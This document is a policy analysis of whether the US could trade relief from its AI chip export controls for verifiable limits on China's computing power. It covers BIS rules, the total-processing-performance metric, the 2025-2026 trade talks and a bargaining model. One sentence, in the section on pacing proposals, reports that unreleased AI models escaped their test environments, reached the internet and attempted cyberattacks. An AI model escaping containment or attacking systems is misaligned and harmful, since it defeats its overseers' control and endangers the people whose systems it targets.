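# Trading relief from US AI chip export controls for verifiable limits on computing power in China

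## What the US controls cover and what a deal would exchange

The United States requires a government licence to send its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The requirement dates from October 2022 and also covers the memory that goes into such chips and much of the machinery that makes them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls, and has since tightened them several times and also loosened them. Some analysts propose a bargain in which the United States would relax some of the controls and China, or both countries, would accept a limit on AI computing power that the other side could check. No known public account of the US-China trade talks of 2025 and 2026 records such a limit.

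### Why chips matter to AI

Developers train an AI model by running many calculations over data until the model performs well. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference. Both use computing power, or compute, and training a leading model takes a great deal of it. Large-scale work often needs thousands of specialised chips, wired together in one data centre and drawing large amounts of electricity, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the compute used to train leading systems doubles about every six months and has grown by a factor of 350 million over 13 years.

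AI development also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people, but governments have little control over those. Anyone can easily copy an algorithm or a trained model. A chip is a physical object that a government can withhold, and Sastry and colleagues add that outsiders can detect large installations and count what is in them, and that a handful of companies control several steps of production. They also caution that some specialised systems perform impressively on far less compute, and that better algorithms reduce the amount a given task needs. A ceiling on compute would therefore mostly constrain the largest general-purpose models, with less effect on narrower systems such as a specialised military application.

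### What the rules restrict

The original rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covered advanced computing chips and the equipment for manufacturing them. It took effect in three steps between October 7 and October 21, 2022. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the definition of a controlled chip, replacing a four-part test with two simpler paragraphs. It also added entries in nine other product categories to cover goods that match the controlled chips' performance.

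In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and further restricted chipmaking equipment. Designers place stacks of HBM beside an AI processor because the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs writes in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* that the package aims to delay China's development of advanced AI and to impair its effort to build its own semiconductor industry. The second aim matters for any deal because chipmaking equipment, unlike finished chips, gives China the means to make more chips without US approval.

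The controls also affect foundries, companies such as TSMC in Taiwan that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. A foundry may not know what a customer intends to do with a chip, and the customer has reasons not to say. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shifted the burden of proof to foundries. Under its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled data-centre chip unless it could show otherwise. For instance, an approved or authorised designer could vouch for the chip's performance, or the foundry could package the chip outside China and attest that it held fewer than 30 billion transistors. A new rule in November 2026 narrowed these exceptions, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU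 Remote Access* (2026).

Most of these factories are outside the United States, so controls that covered only shipments from US ports would miss their output. BIS covers it through the foreign direct product rule, which can require a Taiwanese factory to get a US licence before filling a Chinese order. The rule applies to a good made entirely abroad if the good meets two conditions. It must be going to a destination or buyer that the rule names, and it must have been made either directly with certain US technology or software or in a plant that relies on equipment derived from such technology. In October 2023, for example, BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to its list of restricted companies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that any foundry making chips for those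 companies then needed a BIS licence before delivering them.

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent the use of one in a data centre abroad. BIS closed much of this gap with an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or other restricted countries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a supplier is treated as knowing this if its data-centre customer cannot or will not provide enough information about its users. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-linked buyers. The rule probably raises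 the value of what Washington can offer, because a deal on chips would have been worth less to China while its companies could rent the same chips in Malaysia.

### How the rules measure a chip

BIS defines most controlled chips by a number, total processing performance (TPP). The calculation begins with the multiply-accumulate operation, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Neural networks consist largely of this step. The formula is:

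TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

The 2 is there because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the larger of the two numbers the chip multiplies. Chips generally run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length offsets that gain. A chip that performs 150 trillion multiply-and-add operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16, or 4,800. So does a chip that performs 300 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts, and the maker must add up the results for all the processing units on the chip. BIS ignores the higher speeds that some makers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros.

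A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. Without it, a company could stay below the TPP threshold by selling several small chips instead of one large one. The thresholds below come from the text that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in February 2025. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China still uses that text's definition of TPP.

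| Item | Controlled if |
|---|---|
| Most powerful chips (3A090.a) | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more |
| Chips a step below (3A090.b) | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |
| HBM (3A090.c) | Memory bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre |

Chips that nobody designed or marketed for data centres escape the first two rows if their TPP is below 4,800.

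The remote-computing threshold in the November 2026 rule is 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing a calculation by TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. A single H200 therefore has a TPP of roughly 16,000, more than three times the level at which the strictest chip category begins.

TPP has known limitations. It measures theoretical peak performance, based on the highest figure the manufacturer claims, and omits how fast a chip can fetch data from memory or exchange data with other chips. BIS evidently regards memory as too important to ignore, since its 2026 rule for China limits both memory bandwidth and TPP.

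### What a licence allows

Chips that require a licence can still be exported if the application is approved. BIS and other agencies review each application, and the outcome depends heavily on the review policy that BIS has set for that kind of item. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse the licence unless the applicant can show why its case is exceptional. Most applications for chips to China failed automatically under this policy, according to the lawyer Dilyn Loveless in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. Under "case-by-case review", officials weigh each application on its facts but may still refuse it.

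The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review on January 15, 2026. The change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including the H200. The agency expected about 100 more applications a year because it reasoned that companies apply more readily when refusal is not the default. The change applies only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau, and a shipment to China from a third country still faces a presumption of denial.

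The applicant must also meet many conditions. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment before it leaves, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application claims. For each chip product, the applicant may export to China no more than half the computing power it has shipped to US customers. The applicant must also certify that the chips are not for military use, describe how the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers, and list any remote users in China and seven other places.

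Licences for the most powerful chips also specify a quantity. According to a copy of the regulations as of August 2026 on the website CustomsMobile, applicants must submit a purchase order and state the total TPP of the goods, and BIS generally limits the licence to the amount ordered. Applicants therefore already describe a sale by its number of chips and total computing power, which is roughly the form a negotiated allotment would need.

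BIS can also grant relief by raising a performance threshold or suspending a rule for a fixed time. After the trade truce of October 2025, it suspended a set of September 2025 amendments until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). US law lets the agency make such changes without advance notice or public comment. The January 2026 loosening and the November 2026 tightening both took effect on the day they were published. BIS procedure would therefore not prevent Washington from granting or withdrawing relief quickly.

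### The proposed exchange

Suppose Washington agrees to license 120,000 H200 chips for named Chinese companies over one year, in four lots of 30,000. In return, Beijing agrees to let no data centre in China hold more than 800 million TPP of AI chips, the equivalent of about 50,000 H200s, and to admit inspectors to confirm this. The inspectors report before each lot ships. If they find a larger installation or are refused entry, BIS issues no further licences. The figures are invented, but in most versions of the idea the US allows the sale of a stated quantity of chips in exchange for a stated limit, inspectors check compliance between deliveries, and deliveries stop after a violation.

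Negotiators would have to settle several points even in this simple version. The ceiling has to count chips from every source, or China could comply while filling its largest data centres with domestic processors. Two linked data centres might have to count as one, as they do under the November 2026 rule. TPP is a rate, so a cluster under the ceiling can still complete a very large training run by running for longer. A limit on the total computation in one run would address that directly, but inspectors would then have to learn what the chips had been doing as well as how many there were. Stopping deliveries also doesn't recover chips already delivered, so if the violation is discovered after the second lot, China keeps 60,000 chips.

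Washington has permitted H200 sales on different terms. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow them in exchange for a 25% fee for the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the policy in the agency's announcement, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

That statement, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, is about American industry and includes no commitment by Beijing. The buyer pays for the chips and accepts conditions on their use, but neither the buyer nor the Chinese government accepts a ceiling on the computing power China may build up. Even the 50% condition limits only American exports of one product, and the limit rises with US sales. The laboratory tests take place before the chips leave the country. Ansari argues that the export controls rely on an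 ability to check end use after the sale and detect diversion through other countries, but do not provide it. A deal on compute limits would have to provide that ability, and some of the available methods are much closer to ready than others.

In a more familiar kind of bargain, China might ship more rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, or buy more American soybeans, and Washington might license more chips in return. Customs records would show fairly soon whether the goods had moved. Such a trade could ease a shortage or please farmers, but it would add to China's computing power without capping the total. A compute limit would require China to forgo computing capacity it could otherwise build on its own territory, and to let outsiders confirm that it had done so.

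## How chips entered the trade talks of 2025 and 2026

In May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI safety. Former Biden administration officials have said that the Chinese side tied progress on safety to the United States unwinding its export controls, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). President Xi Jinping also regularly raised the controls in his talks with President Biden. Linking safety to export controls roughly resembles the bargain that some analysts now propose, but the officials' account does not specify what China would have done in return. Progress on safety could have meant anything from signing a joint statement to allowing inspectors into data centres.

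The Biden administration tightened the controls in December 2024 and January 2025. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, later told the news magazine The Wire China that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation", but the Trump administration was already negotiating over them when his remark appeared.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

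In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government had blocked it from selling its H20 chip to China, as Gordon recounts in *U.S.-China chip war* (2025). Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier US rules, and it took a $5.5 billion charge on the stock it could no longer sell. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE, Chinese companies had reportedly bought about a million H20s in 2024, more than twice as many as Huawei's competing Ascend 910B. By late May Washington had also restricted exports of chip design software, aircraft parts and chemicals.

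China, which produces around 90% of the world's rare earths, retaliated against Trump's tariffs with export controls of its own. It stopped exporting rare earths and told its exporters to get a licence before selling them to any foreign client. Carmakers ran short of rare-earth magnets between April and June.

In trade talks in May and June 2025, the United States and China agreed to remove the restrictions each had imposed since April 2. RANE writes that China linked its rare-earth controls to the recent American measures, including the H20 ban. Washington first scaled back its restrictions on chip design software and aircraft parts, which US officials defended as necessary to get rare-earth magnets shipped again. On July 14, Nvidia announced that the administration would approve H20 sales again. The United States had asked for minerals and received some, and nothing in these accounts suggests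 it asked for anything related to AI.

The evidence that the H20 itself was part of the exchange is good but indirect. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, told Gordon that the administration had offered the licences as part of the trade truce. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave a commercial reason in mid-July, saying that Washington should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The administration may have had both motives.

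Each government relaxed a restriction it had imposed only that spring, and the older American controls stayed in place. China regained access to a chip it had been free to buy in March, and eased a countermeasure in return. The episode is therefore a weak precedent for a compute limit, which would require China to give up something it already has.

Chinese officials greeted the reversal with suspicion. Regulators sent letters asking leading companies why they were buying H20s instead of domestic chips, and ordered them not to use Nvidia's chips in government or national security work. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said the H20 was not environmentally friendly, advanced or safe. After Michael Kratsios, one of the officials leading US policy on AI, suggested that Nvidia's chips could carry location tracking to combat smuggling, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia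 to explain whether the H20 posed a security risk. Nvidia replied that its chips had no "kill switches and back doors" and should not have them. Location tracking could also help to check a compute limit, so the summons was an early sign of how Beijing might receive monitoring built into American hardware.

### A fee, and requests for more

On August 11, 2025, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would get export licences in exchange for giving the US government 15% of their revenue from sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI308, in China. The same day he extended the tariff truce with China, which was about to expire. Wang saw the fee as an opportunity to raise revenue from a decision already made. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, asked of the arrangement, "why not expand it?"

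The two senior members of the House committee on China objected. John Moolenaar, its Republican chair, warned against setting a precedent that would encourage the government to license technology that improves China's AI. His Democratic counterpart, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said that putting a price on security concerns signaled to China and US allies that American principles were negotiable "for the right fee". Some lawyers called the fee an unconstitutional tax on exports, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Officials Torpedoed Nvidia's Push to Export AI Chips to China*.

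The arrangement's 15% share of H20 sales also raised very little money at first. Washington had set that price for relief without first establishing that Beijing wanted this particular chip. Shortly after the reversal, Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the H20, and after the Busan summit that autumn Nvidia was still reporting that it had sold none in China since April.

Beijing was reportedly pressing the United States to ease the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as part of the trade talks. According to RANE, this might have been worth more to China than the H20, because China could use more HBM to build better chips of its own. Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C already exceed the H20 in total processing performance, but they have less memory bandwidth, largely because the US controls keep HBM from Chinese chipmakers. No account of the later summits lists HBM relief among the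 results.

Trump said in August that he would be willing to approve a stronger chip, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell with its capabilities reduced by 30% to 50%. Nvidia has said that servers with a full Blackwell processor, the B200, are about three times as powerful as those with the older H100 for training, and about 15 times as powerful for inference. Even a substantially reduced version might therefore have been a large improvement on the H20.

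The administration also held back new restrictions that summer. RANE cites a Financial Times report that officials had told BIS to avoid tough measures against China while the White House tried to arrange a meeting between Trump and Xi. But on August 29 BIS published a rule requiring Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to get individual licences to send equipment to their own factories in China. In September it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to the firms those companies own.

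### The Busan truce

Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025. He had wanted to discuss Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips to China, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials told him the sales would threaten national security. Lutnick and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, also opposed the sales, although both helped lead the trade talks. According to officials cited in the Hindustan Times article, Trump then decided not to raise Blackwell at the meeting.

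Trump said after the talks that he had discussed sales of less advanced chips with Xi and that China would speak to Nvidia about buying some, according to Fortune (2025). Xi left without the concession he had sought on the chip ban.

The United States did relax one export control at Busan, but not the one on chips. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extends the licence requirements for certain blacklisted firms to companies at least half owned by those firms. BIS suspended the rule for a year. Bessent had announced the suspension on November 1 as part of the trade negotiations, and it applied to companies worldwide, according to K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). Washington also cut the average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%.

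In return, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would halt the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl, effectively eliminate its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, and end its retaliation against American chip companies. China also agreed to resume some soybean purchases.

In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for Biden's latest chip controls. After Busan it suspended the ban until November 27, 2026, as Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports. Washington secured the suspension by offering tariff cuts and a concession on the Affiliates Rule, and left in place the chip controls that had provoked the ban.

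### The H200 and the Beijing summit

The largest loosening came after the truce, in December 2025, when Trump decided to allow H200 sales for a 25% fee. The H200 is a stronger chip than the H20, though a generation behind Blackwell, and Beijing made no commitment in return. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the easing on chips and China's suspension of its rare-earth controls as two parts of a mutual de-escalation. That may be accurate as a description of the politics, but China had made its rare-earth promise at Busan, before the H200 decision, and a goodwill gesture doesn't oblige either government to deliver anything further.

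Beijing resisted the H200 as well, despite efforts by Trump and Nvidia, and later let only a few companies buy it in capped quantities. Nvidia took a $400 million charge for unsold H200s in the first half of 2026.

In May 2026 Trump travelled to Beijing, the first visit to China by a US president since 2017, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). China approved an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and agreed to buy $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028. It also agreed to address US concerns about rare earth shortages, the news site Commersant reports. The two governments created a Board of Investment, and a Board of Trade responsible for "non-sensitive goods". Advanced chips are among the most sensitive traded goods, so the main new forum for trade bargaining was set up around other products.

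### AI talks without the export controls

The two countries began talking about AI again in 2026. On the Sunday before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for talks on AI safety, and they agreed on a channel for the governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Greer, who attended, said nobody raised the export controls there. He also said that during the week's trade talks, the US side had taken all the controls that are national security issues "off the table."

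China accepted this, at least in public. Its foreign ministry announced eight results of the summit, including a dialogue on AI risks, and left out its usual complaint about American technology restrictions. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, found the silence "especially strange" given how often Xi had brought up the controls with Biden. He attributes it mainly to China's growing confidence in its own chip industry. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, suggests that strong domestic pressure on both governments kept them quiet.

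At Geneva in 2024, China wanted chip relief before it would make progress on AI safety, but in 2026 it joined a safety dialogue without any. This was convenient for Washington, which gave up nothing for the dialogue, but it also left the United States with no offer of relief to trade for anything more. Cyprus Mail's *Trump-Xi meeting just kicked can down the road* (2026) reports that analysts largely viewed the planned talks as basic crisis management, and that Washington strongly opposed international rules that might take away its competitive advantage.

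The two sides extended the Busan trade truce by two months, to January 10, 2027. They agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in non-security sectors, and China promised to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of the next two years. Bessent called the extra two months a "compliance period" to test whether Beijing would buy the farm goods it had promised. He said China was meeting its soybean target of 25 million tons but lagging on the $17 billion of other farm products, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). US officials also said that rare-earth deliveries were falling short.

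Washington can check these promises against its own trade figures, and it still responded to a shortfall with a short extension. The new AI dialogue gave neither government comparable figures on the other's computing power.

### What the November rule restricts

The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres ended the lull in chip restrictions. Bessent had pushed for it for months, while Lutnick preferred a less restrictive approach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*. BIS released the rule just before Trump left for Asia and, unusually, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

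The rule mainly targets the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains how the new rule restricts this service through the licences that suppliers need for the chips.

A data centre can also come under the rule long after its chips arrive. If it starts renting computing power above the threshold to a Chinese company, BIS treats this as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence. Centres that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain one. American operators abroad are not exempt. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers remote access used to train or supply models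 for Chinese entities, so a company elsewhere cannot simply rent the chips and pass on the finished model. The main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Chris McGuire, a former official on Biden's National Security Council, put the threshold at roughly 200 of the most advanced Blackwell chips. Training or running a leading model takes at least thousands of chips and perhaps hundreds of thousands, so Chinese developers would lose most of what they need from rented centres. How much China depends on those centres is less certain. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that overseas rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7%. ChinaTalk estimates the rented share at two-fifths.

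The separate licence requirement on chips bound for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries exists because of smuggling. According to McGuire, the Southeast Asian countries had become some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. Suppliers that use the exception for US-linked buyers must send BIS monthly reports. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these reports contain the parties, the final destination, the product, its total processing performance, the quantity and the date. They would give the US government a running record of chips in the five countries, but not in China.

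The rule closes a third route, through the foundries. A foundry such as TSMC must generally treat a Chinese designer's advanced chip as a data-centre processor unless the designer has approval or authorisation. McGuire reads this as covering any chip made with 14-nanometre or more advanced technology, whatever the designer says it is for, so a phone maker such as Xiaomi would need a licence for a smartphone processor.

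The rule doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, so McGuire expects Chinese companies to move their rentals from Malaysia to Northern Virginia until BIS closes the gap. He also expects smugglers to move to countries without a licence requirement. WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule, because the agency had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, and Congress has not passed that bill.

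As far as any account shows, Washington asked China for nothing in exchange for holding the rule back, and it published the rule three days before the two presidents met. Washington could still bargain over the rule. BIS reviews the new licences case by case, so a future agreement could allow Chinese companies to rent a stated amount of computing power abroad. The rule is also interim, and BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, nine days after the truce is due to expire.

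### Shenzhen and the weeks after

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. The version from the Chinese news agency Xinhua was more general. It said Xi urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

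This is the nearest the two leaders came in 2026 to a joint commitment about how they would use AI. It concerns who gives the order in a military operation, and a country could honour it however many chips it had. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition". Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but ruled out any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026). A ceiling on American computing power might well be among the regulations he ruled out.

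The summit brought no relief on chips. Bessent said that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that Chinese companies had placed few orders for it, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. He had planned to talk with He Lifeng in Shenzhen about AI safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and an emergency channel. US officials maintained that the export controls were not up for negotiation. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, predicted that China would raise them anyway.

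China's commerce ministry said the November rule violated the understandings between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures. It could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports lapse on November 27. Instead, on November 24 it extended the suspension to January 10, when the rest of the truce expires. At about the same time, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

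Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and could still escalate if Washington's next move went further. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" by working through the friendlier members of Trump's team, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. On either reading, China was using minerals to discourage new chip restrictions and had put off trying to remove the old ones.

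At the start of December 2026, Trump and Xi had yet to hold their next meeting, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, and the truce was due to expire in less than six weeks.

### Whether chips ever bought a compute limit

Washington has twice set fees on chip sales, of 15% and 25%. Both come out of the American seller's revenue and depend on sales that Beijing has discouraged. The evidence that the US traded chip access for minerals is strongest for the H20 in July 2025. At Busan, where China made its broadest promises on minerals, Trump's advisers kept the most valuable chips out of the discussion.

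None of these steps included a limit on China's computing power. The closest thing to one is Beijing's own cap on H200 purchases, which reduces the number of American chips in China. But Beijing imposed the cap to promote domestic processors, can lift it at any time, and does not limit the processors that Chinese companies buy instead.

The governments may have agreed to more than they have announced. Triolo argues that neither will acknowledge progress on chips, because people at home would see it as a concession. He thinks Beijing probably sought private assurances in September about new controls. A promise to delay a rule would be easy to keep secret, but a secret compute limit is much less plausible, since Chinese companies would have to obey it and somebody would have to inspect their data centres.

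The record also shows no sign that Washington ever asked for a limit on China's computing power. It asked for magnets, soybeans, action on fentanyl and a share of Nvidia's revenue, and it got at least promises of each. China's refusal to buy H20s is evidence of how much Beijing values that chip. Nobody is known to have asked China whether it would accept a limit in exchange for something it wanted more, such as HBM.

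## The bargaining logic and the dispute over using the controls this way

If Washington did ask China for a compute limit, Beijing would compare the offer with what it could expect by refusing. Four quantities enter that comparison:

- L is the cost to China of its own limit, including the models it could not train and any lost chance of overtaking the United States.
- R is the value to China of relief from the export controls.
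- S is the value to China of US restraint, such as a ceiling on American training runs.
- T is the value of the losses China avoids by agreeing, if Washington has threatened to tighten the controls otherwise.

China accepts if R + S + T > L. The United States accepts if the Chinese limit is worth more to it (V) than what it loses from the relief (C) and any limit on itself (K), or V > C + K.

### A worked example

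Nobody can measure these quantities in a common unit, so the figures below are illustrative. L is 10 throughout, and only the offer changes.

| Offer to China | R | S | T | Total | China's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief alone | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | Refuses |
| Relief and US restraint | 6 | 5 | 0 | 11 | Accepts |
| The same offer after relief loses half its value | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 | Refuses |
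| The same offer with a credible threat | 3 | 5 | 3 | 11 | Accepts |

Relief could lose value as China's own chips improve. This may already have happened with the H200, which no Chinese company had bought by mid-May 2026 because Beijing objected, according to Brookings' *Ball game’s over*.

The United States must also want the deal. Suppose it values the Chinese limit at 12 but loses 4 by granting the relief and 5 by accepting its own limit, for a net gain of 3. The exchange works partly because the chips are worth 6 to China, while the United States loses only 4 by selling them. If it lost 8 instead, its losses would total 13, more than the 12 it gains, and it would refuse a deal that China was ready to sign.

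V also depends on whether China complies. If Washington saw an even chance that China would secretly ignore the limit, a limit worth 12 with full compliance would be worth about 6, and Washington would again refuse. McGuire says in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that any agreement would be "impossible to verify". If he is right, V is close to zero, and neither relief nor pressure would produce a deal worth having.

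### How a threat differs from a promise

Promising relief burdens the United States if China agrees, because Washington must then allow the chip exports, whereas a threat burdens it if China refuses, because Washington must then carry out the threat or back down. China can turn down an offer of chips and carry on as before, but if it defies a threat and Washington follows through, China ends up worse off and may retaliate, as it did with rare earths in 2025.

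A threat adds to T only if agreeing makes the punishment less likely. Suppose China would lose 6 from tighter controls, and Beijing thinks the chance of them is 80% if it refuses and 30% if it agrees. T is then (0.8 − 0.3) × 6, or 3, the figure in the last row of the table. If Beijing thought tighter controls were equally likely whether or not it agreed, T would be zero, however severe the controls were.

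Recent American policy gives Beijing reason to expect that. BIS published the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres without asking China for anything. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicts that Congress will attach further export controls to the annual defence bill, which was likely to come up for a vote in December. A deal with the president might not protect China from those controls.

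Once a restriction takes effect, Washington can offer to lift it. Before November 19, a promise to hold back the remote computing rule would have counted towards T. Licences granted under the rule now count towards R.

Washington's most serious remaining threat probably concerns chipmaking equipment. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Nick Brown, co-founder of the think tank Center for Technology and Statecraft, argues for cutting off exports of immersion lithography machines, which print fine circuit patterns by projecting light through a film of water. China imported about 90 a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of what the Dutch manufacturer ASML exported. At that rate, China could approach the United States in AI chipmaking capacity within a decade. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would restrict both these exports and the servicing of machines already in China. Chiu (2026),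 in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, argues that existing US rules offer a way to restrict servicing.

Brown wants the cutoff for its own sake, to preserve the American advantage in compute into the 2030s. That makes the threat credible, but it also makes it harder for Beijing to believe that Washington would hold back after China signed, since Washington would be giving up something it wanted anyway. He and his interviewers discuss whether a gradual restriction would be less likely to provoke another rare-earths crisis. It might be, but it would also give Chinese factories time to stockpile parts and machines.

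### Using a threat to reach a mutual deal

In October 2026, Goldstein and Salib proposed in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the United States and China agree on "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced AI. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had just called for a slower pace after unreleased models escaped their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal".

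In the example, a permanent second place would make L very large. Binding both countries may reduce L, because China would no longer stand still while its rival advanced, and it adds S. The threat makes up any remaining shortfall in China's incentive to agree. Unlike relief, a threat also doesn't require Washington to ship computing power to the country whose computing power it wants to limit.

The proposal requires more of Washington than selling chips would, because a mutual deal binds the United States too. How much the United States would lose is disputed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. They follow it through published techniques, for example, and through distillation, in which a developer trains a model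 on the outputs of a stronger one. If American companies delayed each new model by six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

A cap on American computing power would shrink the US lead more, though according to the article the United States would probably stay ahead. Each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so a developer that gives up a large share of its compute loses less capability than one might expect. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, also rejects the claim that China would win if the United States paced its AI development, arguing that the claim rests on a misreading of Beijing's capabilities.

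Restraint might even benefit the country that exercises it, in which case K would be small or even negative. *Demonstrating Restraint*, a 2026 paper on international relations and powerful AI, points out that a preventive war with a rival of similar strength would be extremely damaging to the United States. It treats avoiding such a war as the reason for restraint, and any benefit to the rival as incidental.

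These arguments make a mutual deal easier for Washington to accept but weaken its bargaining position. ChinaTalk's article concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies without an agreement with China. If Beijing expected Washington to slow down anyway, it would have no reason to make concessions in return for American restraint. S would then drop out of the sum, as T does when the punishment is certain.

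### Keeping the controls until there is a treaty

Some supporters of the controls would trade them away, but only as part of a signed treaty. They think China will agree to a joint pause only if it would otherwise be losing the race. If Washington first let China catch up in computing power, China could race from a strong position and would have little reason to sign. They also argue that most of the diplomatic harm from the controls has already happened and that easing them would not undo it. They add that in arms control, countries wait for a treaty before giving up weapons.

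Critics reply that a deal takes trust as well as leverage, and that trust is scarcer. Washington did not impose the controls to negotiate a pause, so Beijing has little reason to treat them as an offer to bargain. Each new restriction makes it more plausible that Washington aims to hold China back. Lifting one might restore some confidence, though it would not return relations to where they stood before 2022.

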